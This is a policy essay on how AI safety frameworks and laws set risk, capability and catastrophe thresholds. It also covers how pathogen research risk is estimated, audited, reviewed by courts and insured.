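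A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for instance by requiring that a model not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a given amount. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds.

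For example, suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 10,000 expected deaths a year from bioterrorism. GovAI estimated that AI would add about that many if it let many more science students make a virus as complex as influenza. The company could set its capability threshold at that level of help, then test how much each new model helps students instead of estimating the chance of an attack each time. If experts later doubled the estimated death toll, the company would have to lower the threshold.

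Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that would justify them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The versions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published that year describe which abilities call for stronger safeguards, but don't give the number of deaths expected from them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a threshold in biology is as strict as one in cyber security.

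### Catastrophe in deaths and dollars

AI laws and company frameworks do contain numbers of deaths, but the numbers describe how large an event has to be before it counts as catastrophic:

| Document | Harm to people | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more |
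| Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions |

The death and dollar thresholds in each row are roughly equivalent. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14 million per life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 71 lives and $200 billion to about 14,000. The companies set much higher thresholds for a catastrophe than the lawmakers do. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would be catastrophic under California's law but not under either company's definition.

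None of these definitions sets a minimum probability. California's law requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't define those words by a probability. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 60 people comes to 0.6 expected deaths, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills a billion comes to 100,000. A company might call the first risk material and dismiss the second as far-fetched, although the second carries more than 150,000 times as many expected deaths.

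The low harm thresholds in the laws are reasonable because the duties they trigger are much less burdensome than a ban. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The developers make these assessments themselves, and they must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators but don't have to use any.

### Who makes the estimate

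In most of these systems, the researcher who proposes a project is the first to assess it. The American pathogen policy relies on the attestation of the investigator, who also helps write the risk-benefit analysis that reviewers later read. Members of the university committee must have no conflict of interest over the research they review, but they work for the university that receives the grant. The agency that makes the final decision may have spent years building up the field.

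An estimate can come out too low even if nobody lies. Suppose five honest experts estimate a project's expected deaths, each with a typical error of one order of magnitude, and the applicant submits the lowest estimate. On average, it will be about 14 times too low. A project with 100,000 expected deaths would then appear to have about 7,000, which is below the 10,000-death threshold, and would avoid review. The estimate can also be too low if a laboratory's director chooses a single expert known to be relaxed about the danger. The funder should therefore choose the estimators and see all their estimates.

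Outsiders have incentives too. A biosecurity expert may get more attention and funding if pathogen research looks dangerous, and a reviewer is more likely to be criticized for approving research that causes a disaster than for delaying research that leads to a vaccine. Someone with no stake may know too little about the research to judge it. A mixed panel is probably the best compromise, with specialists to explain how the experiment works and people from other fields to decide how much to trust the specialists.

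Johnson would let courts review the decision when a government agency assesses its own experiment, as the Department of Energy did with the Brookhaven collider. Courts usually defer to an agency on scientific questions because its staff know more than judges do. Johnson thinks this is a poor reason to defer when the agency has an interest in the experiment going ahead.

Courts have so far not ruled on whether the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider is sound. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop American participation in the collider until there had been a further safety assessment. The judge dismissed the case because the American contribution, about $531 million, was too small a part of the project for the relevant environmental law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court also ruled that the case could not proceed, because the plaintiffs' fear was too speculative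 and the United States couldn't stop a collider in Europe anyway.

In "The Black Hole Case", Johnson suggests that judges, who can't settle a dispute about black holes by redoing the physics, examine whether the safety assessment's theory is well grounded, whether the work contains mistakes, whether the assessors were careless or too trusting, and whether they had something to gain. A court can investigate most of these with ordinary evidence, such as who appointed the assessors and whether anyone tried to prove them wrong. A reviewer would need to know the same things to estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed.

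Court scrutiny might let anyone who can invent a disaster delay an experiment for years. Physicists have already complained about hypotheses that critics tailored to evade every safety argument. A court could reduce this problem by requiring a specific mechanism for the disaster and by ordering a new assessment instead of stopping the experiment indefinitely. However, American law is moving away from Johnson's proposal. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference when reviewing their environmental studies.

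### Audits and liability

Audits are less disruptive than lawsuits and can cover far more projects. The policy lets the American review body audit up to 25% of investigators' attestations that their work is not dangerous. Suppose investigators file 10,000 attestations a year and 20 are wrong. If the body audited the full 25% at random, it would examine about five of the 20 and miss the other 15. If it found no mistakes among the 2,500 it audited, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of about nine mistakes among the other 7,500.

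Random audits can show how often investigators get the answer wrong. To find dangerous projects, though, auditors should spend more time on work with viruses that spread through the air. They could also compare each laboratory's estimates with its accident records. NIH already requires laboratories to report significant accidents within 30 days, and exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately.

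The penalties for a false attestation make an audit more frightening. An investigator or university can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. According to Mondaq's analysis, they could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains money by deception. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. On a $2 million grant, the government could recover $6 million and the whistleblower could receive $1.8 million of it, so a junior colleague who knew what the laboratory was really doing would have a strong incentive to report it.

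This works better for the policy's seven outcomes than it would for expected deaths. If an investigator conceals a plan to make a virus more transmissible, emails and laboratory notebooks can prove it. But an investigator who puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% when it is really 1% can claim the estimate was honest, and a prosecutor would find that hard to disprove. A funder that used the 10,000-death threshold would do better to have investigators attest to the facts behind an estimate, such as past infections and planned experiments, and leave the final calculation to someone else.

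Liability for a pandemic would be a limited incentive because no laboratory could pay the full damages. The pandemic in Klotz's higher estimate would kill 23 million people, a loss of $230 trillion at $10 million per life. If the law instead required the laboratory to carry $1 billion of insurance, and the yearly chance of a pandemic were 1 in 2,700, a fair premium would be about $370,000 a year, while the expected harm would be about $85 billion a year. The premium would be even lower if the insurer expected that nobody could prove where the virus came from.

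Compulsory insurance might still improve the estimates. An insurer would lose money if it underestimated the chance of an accident, so it would have a reason to inspect the laboratory and question its records. It would have much less reason to care how many people the virus might kill, since it would pay the same $1 billion whether the virus killed a million people or a billion.
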